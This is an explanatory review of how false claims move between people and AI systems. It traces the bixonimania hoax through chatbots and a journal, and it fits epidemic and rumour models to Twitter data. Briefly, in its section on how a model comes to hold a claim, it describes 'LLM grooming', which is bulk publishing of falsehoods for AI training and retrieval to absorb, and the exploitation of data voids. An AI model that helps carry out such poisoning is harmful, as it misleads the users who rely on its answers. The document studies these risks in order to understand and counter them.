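# How false claims spread between people and AI systems: models, evidence and interventions

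## The four routes a false claim can take between people and AI systems

A false claim is a checkable statement that is untrue, whether or not the person repeating it knows that. Research on how false claims spread has mostly dealt with people: who hears a rumour, who believes it and who repeats it. AI systems now also receive and repeat false claims. The systems discussed here run on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text to produce new text. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini are LLMs that people use through a chat window. Search engines use LLMs to write the AI summary that appears above their links. An AI agent is an LLM that works through many steps, such as searching, keeping notes, sending messages and publishing.

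Claims move between people and AI systems by four routes. People tell other people, in conversation or by reposting. People's writing gets into AI systems (intake). AI systems present claims to people in answers, summaries and generated posts (emission). AI systems also take in one another's output, either directly, when one agent reads another's message, or more slowly, when a developer trains a new model on web pages that an older model wrote. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy*, warns that this last route could become self-reinforcing, as machine-made errors contaminate the training data of later models while new human writing grows scarce.

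A false claim can also start inside an AI system, without the system having taken it in from elsewhere. LLMs generate text by predicting likely next words, and a likely sentence is sometimes false. Researchers call such output a hallucination. Once a person reposts it, it spreads like any other claim.

The routes differ in reach. A person who believes a false claim may tell a few friends. A widely used model that has picked up the same claim can repeat it to everyone who asks a relevant question, including people in many countries on the same day who have no connection to each other. For intake, a handful of companies decide what goes into their systems, but almost anyone can publish a web page that those companies could include.

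### How a language model comes to hold a claim

Saying that a model "holds" a claim means that the model tends to state the claim as true when someone asks a relevant question. The term does not imply conviction.

A false claim can enter an AI system through training. A developer gathers text up to some cut-off date and adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until the model predicts that text well. A claim that recurs across many pages shifts those weights. The model usually doesn't store the claim in a single place, so nobody can simply find it and delete it.

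Retrieval can introduce a false claim without changing the model's weights. When a user asks a question, software around the model runs a search and adds some of the documents it finds to the model's input, and the model composes its answer from them. One page can be enough if the search ranks it highly, which happens most easily in a data void, a topic on which reliable pages are scarce. Some publishers exploit both training and retrieval by putting out false claims in bulk for machines to pick up, a practice known as LLM grooming. Retrieval can also introduce false claims when nobody is trying to deceive. Shao gives the example of Google's AI summary, which in February 2025 presented as fact an April Fool's joke about microscopic bees powering computers.

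False claims can also spread through memory. A chatbot processes the whole conversation so far, or as much of it as fits, each time it replies, so anything the user typed earlier can affect later replies. Many chatbots and agents also save notes and load them in later sessions. A false claim in a saved note can be hard to spot because the note often keeps the conclusion and drops the source.

| Where the claim sits | Time from publication to a first answer | What removes it |
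|---|---|---|
| The model's weights (training) | Usually months, since the developer has to train and release a model first | New training, on cleaned data or aimed at the claim; deleting the original page does nothing to a finished model |
| A search index (retrieval) | Hours to weeks, depending on how soon the search engine finds the page | Taking the page down or ranking it lower, once the index catches up |
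| The current conversation | Immediate, once someone types or pastes the claim | Starting a new conversation |
| An agent's saved notes | Immediate, and then again in every session that loads the note | Finding and deleting the note and any copies of it |

A chatbot with web search can draw on all of these in a single answer, and someone who sees only the answer often cannot tell which of them supplied the claim. But if a chatbot repeats a claim within days of its first publication, it is far more likely to have retrieved the claim than to have learned it in training.

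### Bixonimania, from blog post to medical journal

One hoax spread by several of these routes and left dated records. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, was teaching students where the data behind LLMs come from and wanted an example they could trace from start to finish. In early 2024, she and her team invented an eye condition, bixonimania, which supposedly turns the eyelids pink after too much blue light from screens. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, the team published two posts on the blogging site Medium and two papers on a preprint server, where researchers post work that has not yet been reviewed. The first blog post went up on 16 March. Osmanovic Thunström ran no campaign to promote any of the material. She told Scientific American, in *This researcher made up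 a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, that she had expected some filter to stop the preprints and had thought there were too few blog posts to register.

The first preprint, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania*, by the fictional Izgubljenovic, Tippet and colleagues (2024), went online on 26 April. Its abstract gives a prevalence of roughly 1 in 90,000 and reports a machine-learning model that detects the condition with 92% accuracy. The second preprint, *Bixonimania*, by Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep (2024), followed on 6 May and took the form of a randomised controlled trial.

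Anyone who read the second preprint carefully would have realised it was fake. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates roughly as "lying loser", and the methods section describes the recruitment of "fifty made-up individuals". The participants have skin types Q and Z on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I to VI, and are exposed to "blue light" of 500 to 700 nanometres, a range that runs from green to red. The listed funders are the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation, "for its work in advanced trickery", and the Galactic Triad. But the abstract leaves out the funding jokes and has the usual features of a clinical trial, including two groups, p-values and a call for further research. A reader or a program that stopped there would have had only the odd wavelengths and skin types as signs that the paper was fake.

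Chatbots were repeating the claim before that second preprint existed. *Smithsonian* magazine quotes several answers from April 2024, which it takes from Chris Stokel-Walker's feature on the hoax in *Nature* of 7 April 2026. Microsoft's Copilot produced the sentence "Bixonimania is indeed an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Gemini produced "Bixonimania is a condition caused by excessive exposure to blue light". ChatGPT assessed whether users' symptoms might amount to bixonimania. *BIXONIMANIA & CO*, by the ophthalmologist Heilig, also relies on *Nature* and notes that the AI search engine Perplexity gave information on the prevalence of bixonimania on 27 April.

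Some of these answers are weak evidence that the system had picked up the false claim, because they came from questions that named the disease. A model that has never encountered the word may still produce something plausible about it. Copilot's sentence, taken alone, could be such a guess. Gemini's is less likely to be a guess, because nothing in the word "bixonimania" suggests blue light, although the person asking may have mentioned it. The strongest evidence comes from cases where the user described only symptoms and the system brought up the name. Systems did this too, but not readily. When Osmanovic Thunström tried it, the chatbot first went through conjunctivitis, allergies and other real conditions, and reached bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen. None of these accounts gives the number of questions asked or the share of answers that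 named the disease, so they don't show how often an ordinary patient would have encountered it.

The chatbots' answers of April 2024 fit retrieval better than training. Copilot and Perplexity were both built around live web search, and Perplexity's answer came one day after the first preprint went online, though its source may have been the March blog entry, titled "How many people suffer from Bixonimania?". A developer could hardly have collected that entry in mid-March, trained a model on it and released the model by April. Osmanovic Thunström mostly explains the result through training data, particularly Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has been copying the web since 2007 and whose archive many developers use. Training may well have carried the claim into later models, but the April 2024 answers are poor evidence for that.

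The claim then appeared in a medical journal, *Cureus*, on 27 November 2024, in a study of 250 patients with dark circles under their eyes at a hospital in Haryana, India. In *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) reported that patients with worse darkening spent more time at screens, from about three hours in mild cases to more than six and a half in severe ones. Directly after discussing screen time, they described bixonimania as "an emerging form" of the condition, linked to blue light, and cited the second preprint. The invented disease's supposed link to blue light fit their finding. Their reference list gives the preprint's full title, which ends in "an RCT with an r-BS design".

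Osmanovic Thunström told SEE Check, a network of fact-checkers in south-eastern Europe, that the authors had probably asked an AI system for rare conditions to mention, checked that the reference it gave them looked legitimate, and cited the preprint without reading it. SEE Check reports the use of AI-assisted searches as fact. Her explanation is a reasonable guess, but nothing in the article settles whether it is right. An ordinary web search for blue light and eyelid pigmentation could have led to the same preprint, and people were citing papers they had not read long before chatbots. If the authors found the preprint through a web search, this part of the story is people misleading people, with no AI involved.

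The journal's retraction notice also leaves the matter open, as it does not mention AI. The notice is indexed under the authors' names as Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2026), *Retraction*. The editor-in-chief retracted the article on 30 March 2026, citing three irrelevant references, one of them to a fictitious disease, and a loss of confidence in the "accuracy or provenance" of the work. The authors disagree with the retraction.

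Another link, from the journal article back into AI systems, also rests on inference. Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that the peer-reviewed citation made the models treat the disease as more real. Her claim is plausible, since search rankings and training filters tend to favour journals, but she offered no comparison of the models' answers before and after November 2024.

The false claim took far longer to correct than to spread. According to Tangermann, in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*, the journal retracted the paper 16 months after publication, and only after *Nature* had contacted the journal. The preprint server took down the second preprint on 10 April 2026, three days after the *Nature* feature and 23 months after posting it. Its withdrawal notice cites "fabricated and non-authentic content". Meanwhile, ChatGPT's answers had become inconsistent. Tangermann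 reports that in March 2026 it described bixonimania to *Nature* as "probably a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label", then gave the opposite answer a few days later.

### Hearing, believing and sharing

Saying that a claim "spreads" can mean that more people encounter it, accept it or repeat it. Bixonimania shows that these can happen separately. Osmanovic Thunström published the claim knowing it was false. The journalists who exposed it also repeated it without believing it, probably to far more readers than the preprints ever had. Some chatbot users may have believed it and told nobody. Banchhor and colleagues repeated it in print as fact, and if the guess that they hadn't read the reference they cited is right, they had given very little thought to whether it was true.

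The same distinctions apply to AI systems, with some adjustment. A model has "heard" a claim if the claim is in its training text or current input. The nearest thing to belief that an outsider can measure is how often the model asserts the claim across many questions in varied wordings. ChatGPT's reversal in March 2026 illustrates why a single answer is not enough. Models usually choose their words partly at random, and different search results can change the answer. A model's state is therefore better recorded as a probability than as a yes or no.

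People and chatbots differ more in how they share claims. People choose when to post, while a chatbot mostly states a claim when someone's question calls for it. A model might affirm that bixonimania is real every time a user names it, yet almost never bring it up with a user who complains of sore eyes. Since hardly anyone asks about a disease they haven't heard of, how often the model mentions it to users who haven't named it better indicates how many new people the claim will reach. A test made up only of direct questions would not measure this. Agents that publish on their own are more like people in this respect.

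Any model of how false claims spread between people and AI systems therefore has to track who holds the claim, who is exposed to it and by which route, and who passes it on. It also needs a separate timescale for each route, because a claim can enter a search index overnight but leave an AI model's weights only when a developer trains a new version. It should also record where each copy came from. SEE Check points out that if nobody had exposed the hoax, later papers could have cited the *Cureus* article, and the disease would have seemed to have several independent sources when all of them went back to one.

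Mixing up these events distorts the reproduction number, which is the average number of new spreaders that one spreader creates and the quantity epidemic models rely on most. If a chatbot gives a false claim to a thousand people and none of them repeats it, the chatbot has produced a thousand hearers, an unknown number of believers and no new spreaders.

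## Epidemic models of rumours

The reproduction number comes from the study of infectious disease, where researchers use compartmental models. These models divide a population into states, such as "has not heard" and "is spreading", and give the rates at which people move between them. Applied to rumours, they can estimate whether a rumour will take off, how many people will hear it and what would stop it. The estimates depend heavily on why people stop spreading the rumour, and those reasons differ from the reasons people recover from an illness.

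### SIR, the basic epidemic model

In the SIR model each person is susceptible, infected or recovered. For a rumour, these become people who have not heard it, people who are passing it on and people who have stopped. Let s, i and r be the fractions of the population in the three states. Apart from the choice of time unit, these are the equations that Gog and Hollingsworth (2021), in *Epidemic interventions*, use as a benchmark for more elaborate models:

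ds/dt = −βsi

di/dt = βsi − γi

dr/dt = γi

The transmission rate β is the number of people per day whom one infected person would infect if everyone were still susceptible. An infection lasts 1/γ days on average, where γ is the recovery rate, so an early case produces R = β/γ new cases. As the susceptible fraction s shrinks, more contacts are with people who can't be infected, and the number of infected people starts to fall once s drops below 1/R.

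One can find the total number of people infected by counting contacts, as *Quantifying the impact of individual and collective compliance with infection control measures* does. Let A be the fraction of the population that has caught the disease by the end. Each of those people made R infectious contacts on average, so an average member of the population received R × A of them. If the contacts fall at random, the chance of receiving none is e^(−RA). The people who received none are the ones who escaped, which gives the final-size equation:

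1 − A = e^(−RA)

For R = 1.5 the solution is A ≈ 0.58, so the epidemic reaches 58% of people and dies out with the other 42% still susceptible. Only about 6% are infected at the peak. Near the threshold, small changes in R greatly change the share of people reached, which is 18% at R = 1.1, 80% at R = 2 and 94% at R = 3. These figures apply only to epidemics that take off. At R = 1.5, a chain that starts from a single person dies out early by chance about two times in three.

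### Spreaders who stop because the news is old

In *Epidemics and Rumours*, Daley and Kendall (1964) accepted that the mathematics of epidemics could describe rumours, but warned that even the qualitative results might differ from what the analogy suggests. In their own model, people spread a rumour until they meet someone who already knows it, whereas a sick person recovers whether or not anyone else is sick.

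The model has three groups, called ignorants, spreaders and stiflers. An ignorant who meets a spreader becomes a spreader. A spreader who meets a stifler becomes a stifler too, and when two spreaders meet, both stop. Maki and Thompson simplified this in a 1973 textbook by giving each contact a direction, so that only the spreader who started the conversation stops. In a very large population both versions lead to the same equations, as Belen and Pearce (2004), in *Rumours with general initial conditions*, show. With x for the fraction of ignorants, y for spreaders and z for stiflers, and time measured so that each spreader makes one contact per unit, the equations are:

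dx/dt = −xy

dy/dt = xy − y(1 − x)

dz/dt = y(1 − x)

Dividing the second equation by the first removes time and leaves dy/dx = 1/x − 2. Integrating gives y = ln x − 2x + C. At the start almost everyone is ignorant, so x = 1 and y = 0, which makes C = 2. The rumour ends when no spreaders remain, so setting y to zero gives the final-size equation:

ln x + 2(1 − x) = 0

The solutions are x = 1, the state before the rumour began, and x ≈ 0.203, which means about 20% of people never hear it. Belen and Pearce mention that a misprint gave this value as 0.238 for the Maki-Thompson version, and that several later papers repeated the error.

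This result can be explained by counting tellings. Everyone who hears the rumour receives one successful telling and later makes one failed telling, after which they stop spreading it. That makes two tellings per person who hears, the same as in an SIR epidemic with R = 2, which also leaves 20% of people uninfected. *The Proportion of the Population Never Hearing a Rumour* (2020) extends the model to spreaders who stop only after k failed tellings. When k = 2, there are three tellings per person who hears, and only about 6% of people never hear the rumour.

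Chance matters much less in the Maki–Thompson model than in SIR. Results collected in *Moderate deviations for the Maki–Thompson rumour model* (Wang and Yang, 2026) imply that in a population of 10,000, the share who never hear the rumour typically varies by only half a percentage point between runs. The probability that the rumour stops after reaching a single person is 1/n² in a population of n, or one in a hundred million when n is 10,000.

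Belen and Pearce also let the rumour start with many spreaders, because television or radio can tell many people at once. Even if nearly everyone begins as a spreader, about 37% of the few remaining ignorants never hear the rumour. Almost every conversation is then between two people who already know it, so each spreader makes about one contact before falling silent. Each ignorant is therefore told once on average, and the chance of never being told is 1/e, or about 37%.

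### Forgetting brings back the threshold

An SIR epidemic with R below 1 dies out. The Maki-Thompson model has no such threshold, because spreaders stop only when they meet someone who already knows the rumour, and at first hardly anyone does. Even an implausible rumour therefore spreads. If meeting someone who hasn't heard the rumour is only a tenth as likely to create a new spreader as meeting someone who has is to silence the spreader, the rumour still reaches about 18% of people.

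Real people also forget a rumour or lose interest in it without anybody telling them that it is stale. Nekovee, Moreno and colleagues (2008), in *Theory of rumour spreading in complex social networks*, added this to the model. If everyone has k contacts, their equations are:

dx/dt = −λkxy

dy/dt = λkxy − αky(1 − x) − δy

Here λ is the rate at which a contact turns an ignorant into a spreader, α the rate at which contact with an informed person silences a spreader, and δ the rate at which spreaders stop on their own. The fraction A of people who ever hear the rumour satisfies A = 1 − e^(−εA), where ε = (λ + α)k/(αk + δ). The rumour spreads widely only if ε is above 1. Without forgetting (δ = 0), ε equals 1 + λ/α, which is always above 1. With forgetting, ε is above 1 only if λk/δ is above 1, which is the same threshold as in the SIR model.

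The stifling rate α does not affect this threshold because spreaders rarely meet one another while few people know the rumour. They forget at the same rate throughout. Stifling does limit how far a successful rumour spreads. With λk = 0.3 and δ = 0.2 per day, a rumour reaches 58% of people without stifling and 31% when α equals λ.

### Uneven numbers of contacts

The models so far assume that everyone has the same number of contacts and can meet anyone. On social media, a few accounts have enormous audiences. *Epidemic processes in complex networks*, a 2014 review, reports that when the model includes forgetting, the threshold is inversely proportional to the average of the squared number of contacts. Squaring gives great weight to well-connected people, who are more likely to hear a rumour and can also tell more people.

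Two populations can both average ten contacts per person but differ in how easily a rumour takes off. If everybody has exactly ten contacts, the average squared number of contacts is 100. If 99% of people have five contacts and 1% have 505, it is 2,575, and a rumour can take off at a spreading rate about 26 times lower. In scale-free networks, where a few hubs have very many links, the average square keeps growing with the size of the network and the threshold shrinks towards zero. Nekovee and colleagues found that rumours also spread faster at first on such networks, and faster still when well-connected people tend to link to one another.

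Hubs can also limit a rumour's spread. In simulations of the Maki-Thompson model without forgetting, which the same review describes, fewer people heard the rumour on scale-free networks than on networks where people have similar numbers of contacts. This is probably because hubs soon contact people who already know the rumour, and so stop spreading it early. Nekovee and colleagues also cite simulations by Zanette on small-world networks, where most links are local and a few are long. In these simulations, a rumour could die out near its source if the network had too few long links. The original model thus lacks a threshold partly because it lets everyone meet everyone.

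### Claims that need more than one telling

SIR and the original rumour models describe simple contagion, in which one exposure can be enough. *Large language models for spreading dynamics in complex systems* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with complex contagion, in which people need reinforcement from several contacts, especially before doing something costly, risky or unfamiliar. In the usual model of complex contagion, a person adopts a behaviour only once the fraction of their contacts who have adopted it reaches a personal threshold.

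Someone who follows ten accounts and has a threshold of 30% reposts a claim once three of those accounts have posted it, but not before. Under simple contagion with a 10% chance per exposure, the same person would have a 10% chance of reposting after one post and a 27% chance after three.

A simple contagion can cross a single friendship that joins two close-knit groups, but a complex one stalls there because the person on the far side knows only one spreader. The reproduction number is also a poor guide to whether a complex contagion will spread. A lone spreader may convert nobody, which gives R = 0, even though three spreaders with overlapping audiences can start a large cascade.

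A rumour can reach more people even if they need to hear it more than once before spreading it. *The role of multiple repetitions on the size of a rumor* (2020) modifies the Maki-Thompson model so that people start spreading only after hearing the rumour a set number of times. If that number is two, solving the equations shows that about 12% of people never hear the rumour, compared with 20% in the original model. About 25% hear it once and never pass it on, and about 63% become spreaders. There are fewer spreaders than in the original model, but each continues for longer because meeting someone who has heard the rumour only once does not make a spreader stop.

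A false claim can plausibly be a simple contagion when people only repeat it and a complex one when they act on it. One post from a friend is enough for someone to repeat that a celebrity has died, but refusing a vaccine because of a rumour probably takes more than that.

### Fitting the models to Twitter

For decades researchers developed rumour models without checking them against records of real rumours. In *The power of a good idea*, Bettencourt, Cintrón-Arias and colleagues (2005) called this a serious gap. They fitted several epidemic models to the spread of Feynman diagrams, a method of calculation in physics, through the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union. To count the authors who used the diagrams, they went through the main physics journals page by page. One of their models, SEIZ, became popular for modelling social media.

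SEIZ has four states: susceptible (S), exposed (E), infected (I) and sceptic (Z). Exposed people have encountered the idea but not yet adopted it. They may adopt it after further contact with an infected person, or on their own after a delay. A susceptible person who meets an infected person either adopts the idea at once or becomes exposed. A susceptible person who meets a sceptic either becomes a sceptic or becomes exposed, since the encounter draws attention to the idea.

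In *Epidemiological Modeling of News and Rumors on Twitter*, Jin, Dougherty and colleagues (2013) applied SEIZ to four true news stories and four rumours. They counted anyone who tweeted about a story as infected. "Sceptics" were people who heard the story and did not tweet, whatever they believed. For comparison, they fitted SIS, which has only susceptible and infected states. The average error was 0.069 for SIS and 0.045 for SEIZ.

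Most of that improvement came from the true stories, where the average error fell from 0.061 to 0.026. For the rumours it fell only from 0.077 to 0.064, and SIS did slightly better on the rumour that the world would end in December 2012. SEIZ also has six adjustable rates and probabilities, while SIS has two, and the team had to fit the starting size of every group as well, since nobody knows how many Twitter users could have seen a given story. A model with more free parameters will usually fit better, whether or not it describes what people did.

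The fitted values give more reason for doubt. For the Boston Marathon bombing, sceptics were estimated to be about 310,000 times more effective at creating new sceptics than tweeters were at directly creating new tweeters. Taken literally, this result means that people who posted nothing spread the story. Jin and colleagues sensibly inferred that media outside Twitter had caused most of the spread, but that means a parameter for contact between users was reflecting the influence of something like television.

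They also proposed using the fits to tell rumours from news, by comparing the rates at which people enter and leave the exposed state. The ratio of these rates was low for all four rumours and high for three of the four true stories, but it was also low for the fourth, Michelle Obama's appearance at the Oscars. Eight stories are far too few to establish such a test. *Misinformation Propagation in the Age of Twitter*, a later paper by members of the same team, found that Ebola rumours could spread just like true news.

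*CD-SEIZ* (2020) added a cognitive component to SEIZ and tested it on 1,000 Twitter cascades (the trees of reposts that descend from an original post) about the White Helmets, a Syrian rescue organisation. The extended model fitted the cascades more closely than the original. Predicting a rumour's spread is harder than fitting a model to it afterwards. *A Comprehensive Low and High-level Feature Analysis for Early Rumor Detection* (2017) again found that SEIZ fitted better than SIS, but the parameters were inaccurate when only the first few hours of data were available, which is when a forecast would be most useful.

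### Different mechanisms, the same curve

A model's good fit to data cannot show why people stopped spreading a rumour. For example, rearranging the equations of Nekovee and colleagues gives the SIR model with β = (λ + α)k and γ = αk + δ. The number of people who have not heard the rumour then follows the same path as in SIR, and the curve of spreaders differs only by a constant factor.

Suppose people stop spreading one rumour only because they forget it, and another only because they find that others already know it. With the rates below, the number of spreaders follows a curve of the same shape for both rumours, but the second has three times as many spreaders at every moment. A researcher who counts posts could not detect this difference without knowing what share of spreaders post.

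| | Spreaders forget | Spreaders find the news is old |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of creating new spreaders (λk) | 0.3 per day | 0.1 per day |
| Rate of stifling (αk) | 0 | 0.2 per day |
| Rate of forgetting (δ) | 0.2 per day | 0 |
| Share of people who hear the rumour | 58% | 58% |
| Share who hear it if λ falls by a third | Close to 0; the rumour dies out | 45% |

If a platform made people a third less likely to pass the claim on, it would stop the first rumour but only reduce the spread of the second. Researchers could not tell from the original curve which result to expect. They would have to intervene and measure the response, or directly observe why individuals stop passing the claim on.

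The same difficulty affects a recent attempt to add psychology to SIR. In *Integrating Persuasion Theory into the Epidemiological Modelling of Health Misinformation Spread*, Sikosana, Maudsley-Barton and Ajao (2026) drew on the elaboration likelihood model, which holds that people either weigh a message's arguments or rely on surface cues such as its tone and popularity. They let the transmission rate vary over time with the sentiment of posts, the number of likes and retweets, and the word count, a proxy for mental effort. Their main dataset, FibVID, holds about 360,000 tweets on COVID-19 misinformation from March to July 2020. The root-mean-square error, a measure of the typical gap between model and data, fell by 5.5%, from 906 to 856.

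That gain is over their own model with a constant transmission rate, which they present as a six-state extension of SIR. No term connects its three disease states to its three misinformation states, so the misinformation half is ordinary SIR. Its fitted rates, β = 0.204 and γ = 0.139, give R = 1.47. The standard SIR formulas then predict that the misinformation will reach 56% of people and peak at 6%, the same figures the team reports.

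A gain of 5.5% is small for a model with three additional coefficients. The team fitted the extended model to two more datasets but did not report how the constant-rate version performed on them. They also listed robustness checks that they did not run. One coefficient had an unexpected sign, with more likes and retweets associated with slower spread. Sikosana and colleagues suggest that moderation or timing might explain this, acknowledge that several combinations of parameters can produce similar curves, and do not claim to have measured causes. The study is fair evidence that a varying transmission rate can fit the data a little better, but it provides little evidence about whether persuasion works as the theory describes.

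### Recommendation, broadcast, wording and motive

On a social media platform, β depends partly on the company's decisions. Chung, Chaddha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Generative AI and Digital Ecosystem Resilience* that recommendation systems change the contact rate by favouring posts that get a reaction. An estimate of β from one month may no longer hold after the platform changes its ranking. β can also rise during a single cascade, as early reactions bring the post a larger audience.

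Broadcast can carry a claim to many people even if nobody repeats it, in which case the reproduction number R is zero. If a television channel or a popular chatbot each day reaches 1% of the people who have not yet heard the claim, half the population will have heard it after 69 days. A model that covers both broadcast and repetition needs a separate term for each. A model of a population of people and AI systems may also need more than one reproduction number.

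The standard equations also treat a rumour as fixed, while people reword rumours, exaggerate them and attach them to new events. Someone who was tired of the old version may pass on the new one, which in SIR would amount to losing immunity. Jiang and colleagues describe simulations in which LLMs play the people and respond to the wording of a message, so its content can affect who passes it on. Such simulations can include more of the relevant factors, but researchers still have to show that the simulated people behave like real ones.

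These models also leave out people's motives. Bettencourt and colleagues note that people usually pass on ideas deliberately and often seek out new ones, whereas they try to avoid diseases. SIR puts everyone who repeats a claim into one infected state, whether or not they believe it, although some later models add a correction that competes with the claim. The Twitter data don't separate believers from other users either. For one rumour, that Fidel Castro was close to death, Jin and colleagues collected tweets by searching for his name and that of the doctor who had started the story. The number of tweets rose around 21 October 2012, when a former Venezuelan vice president denied the rumour and released pictures of himself with Castro. Some of the "infected" users in that rise were probably passing on the denial.

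## How false claims spread among people on social media

Epidemic models of rumours need measured rates, such as how many new spreaders a false claim creates compared with a true one. Most large measurements come from Twitter, now X, because researchers could download its posts in bulk for years. From these data, researchers can tell who shared a claim, but they can estimate only roughly who saw it and learn very little about who believed it.

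### True and false claims on Twitter

Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018), in *The spread of true and false news online*, compared about 126,000 retweet cascades from 2006 to 2017, involving some 3 million people. They searched Twitter for replies that linked to any of six fact-checking websites, found the tweet that had prompted each reply, and collected its retweets. They used the fact-checkers' verdicts to classify each claim as true, false or mixed.

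Vosoughi and colleagues found that false claims spread further and faster than true ones on Twitter. They counted the people who tweeted or retweeted a claim, not those who only saw it. By this measure, true claims rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false cascades routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True claims also took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. No true claim travelled more than ten retweets from the original tweet, but some false ones travelled 19 or more. False political claims spread furthest.

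The people who spread false claims had fewer followers on average, tweeted less and had joined Twitter more recently, so well-connected accounts do not explain the difference. After adjusting for such characteristics of the original poster, the team found that false claims were 70% more likely to be retweeted than true ones. Bots accelerated true and false claims about equally, so they do not explain the difference either.

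Novelty may be part of the reason. The team compared the rumours that about 5,000 users retweeted with a sample of the tweets those users could have seen in the previous 60 days. False rumours differed more from those earlier tweets than true ones did, and replies to them expressed more surprise and disgust. The team did not claim that novelty caused the retweets.

The study's method of collecting cascades could have biased its comparison of true and false claims. A true claim entered the data only if somebody had doubted it enough for a fact-checker to investigate it and a Twitter user had posted a link to the fact-check, so most ordinary true news is missing. As a check, three students investigated 13,240 other cascades that none of the six fact-checking organisations had covered, and the results were nearly identical. This makes it unlikely that fact-checkers' choices produced the result.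 But an algorithm had identified those cascades as rumours, so this check also compared false rumours only with true rumours, not with true news in general.

### Comparing cascades of equal size

Cascades with more retweets tend to be deeper and broader, whatever they are about. Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, therefore compared true and false cascades of equal size in the same Twitter data. Almost all the differences in shape disappeared. Their method can detect such differences, since cascades of videos, pictures, news and petitions still differed from one another after matching.

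The finding that false cascades are larger still holds. In Stanford University's *The best way to counter fake news is to limit person-to-person spread* (2021), Juul attributes the differences in pattern to false news passing from person to person at a higher rate. Models may therefore need only a higher transmission rate for false claims, without a separate mechanism.

The difference in that rate could be small. *Branching process descriptions of information cascades on Twitter* (Gleeson, Onaga and colleagues, 2021) estimated R directly by counting how many further retweets each retweet led to. The average was 0.46 for tweets about Ireland's 2015 referendum on same-sex marriage and 0.90 for a sample of web links from 2010. Neither set was limited to false claims, and the second over-represents popular links, so 0.90 may be too high for links in general.

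When R is below 1 and stays the same from one generation to the next, the average cascade contains 1/(1 − R) posts, or 10 posts at R = 0.90 and 20 at R = 0.95. So if people become 6% more willing to pass a claim on, its average cascade can double in size.

*Mechanisms of True and False Rumor Sharing in Social Media* (2022) offers some evidence that true and false rumors spread differently even when their cascades are the same size. It analyses individual retweets while holding cascade size fixed, and still associates falsehood with higher retweet counts, especially further from the original tweet. Cascades of equal size contain the same number of retweets, so this result probably concerns where in the cascade the retweeting happens.

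Measuring a cascade's shape also has a more basic problem. Twitter's data credit every retweet to the original poster, even if the retweeter saw the post through someone else, so researchers have to guess the path. DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues (2024), in *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics*, rebuilt 28,062 of the Vosoughi cascades under nine sets of assumptions about whom people are likely to retweet. For cascades of roughly 100 accounts or more, two reconstructions of the same cascade typically had an overlap below 0.2, on a scale where 1 means identical. The original reconstruction had assumed that people never retweet an account they don't follow, yet about half the posts in X's "For you" feed come from such accounts. Cascade size does not depend on the guessed path, which is another reason to trust it more than depth or breadth.

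*Emotions explain differences in the diffusion of true vs. false social media* reports that false cascades on Twitter lasted about 150 hours on average and true ones about 72. A cascade's lifetime covers many people in succession, so these figures don't measure 1/γ, the time that one person keeps spreading a rumour. Larger cascades would probably last longer even if 1/γ were the same.

Liu, Rahimian and Garimella studied 5.1 million messages from about 6,000 WhatsApp groups in India. Harmful messages, which included hate speech and propaganda as well as misinformation, spread deeper and more broadly than others. This resembles the original Twitter result and raises the same question of how much of the difference would remain after matching cascades on size.

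### A few accounts do most of the sharing

Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues (2019), in *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election*, matched Twitter accounts to voter registration records, which gave them 16,442 active accounts belonging to real people. They listed 300 "fake news" sources instead of checking individual stories. These sources were websites that look like news outlets but lack the editorial processes that make news reliable. The researchers estimated what each person could have seen by sampling tweets from the accounts that person followed.

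About 16 people, or 0.1% of the panel, shared 80% of the links to fake news sources, and 1% of the panel received 80% of the exposure to these sources. The typical heavy sharer tweeted 71 times a day, compared with once every ten days for the typical panel member. Among people who shared any political content, fewer than 5% on the left or in the centre ever shared a link to a fake news source, compared with 11% on the right and 21% on the extreme right.

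In *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter*, Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg (2024) studied 664,391 registered voters during the 2020 election and found that 2,107 of them, or 0.3%, posted 80% of the links to fake news sources. An earlier study had identified only sixteen such people, too few to say much about who they were. The 2,107 "supersharers" had an average age of 58, 59% were women and 64% were registered Republicans. At most about 7% appeared to be bots. Three quarters of their tweets were retweets, and the timing of their posts was much like other people's, so most seem to have posted by hand.

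About 5.2% of the panel followed at least one supersharer, and supersharers supplied almost a quarter of the fake news available to their average follower. But these followers chose to follow supersharers and may have wanted such material anyway. The figures don't show what they would have seen otherwise.

An average R can be badly misleading in such a population. Based on the 2020 figures, the average supersharer posted about 1,250 times as many links to fake news sources as the average other panel member. Suppose a false claim has R = 2, supersharers make up 80% of its new spreaders, and every spreader has the same mix of people in their audience. Each spreader then recruits an average of 1.6 supersharers and 0.4 other people.

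| Situation | New supersharers per spreader | Other new spreaders | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original audience | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Audience without supersharers | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Everyone except supersharers shares 75% less | 1.6 | 0.1 | 1.7 |
| Only supersharers share 75% less | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

An R of 2 does not mean that the claim will grow in every audience, and it is not enough to predict what happens when people share less. If 99.7% of people cut their sharing by three quarters, R would fall only to 1.7 and the claim would keep spreading. The spread would end if the other 0.3% made that cut instead.

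This calculation applies an average over a whole election to a single claim. A claim that catches on with ordinary users may depend much less on supersharers. Real audiences are also not evenly mixed.

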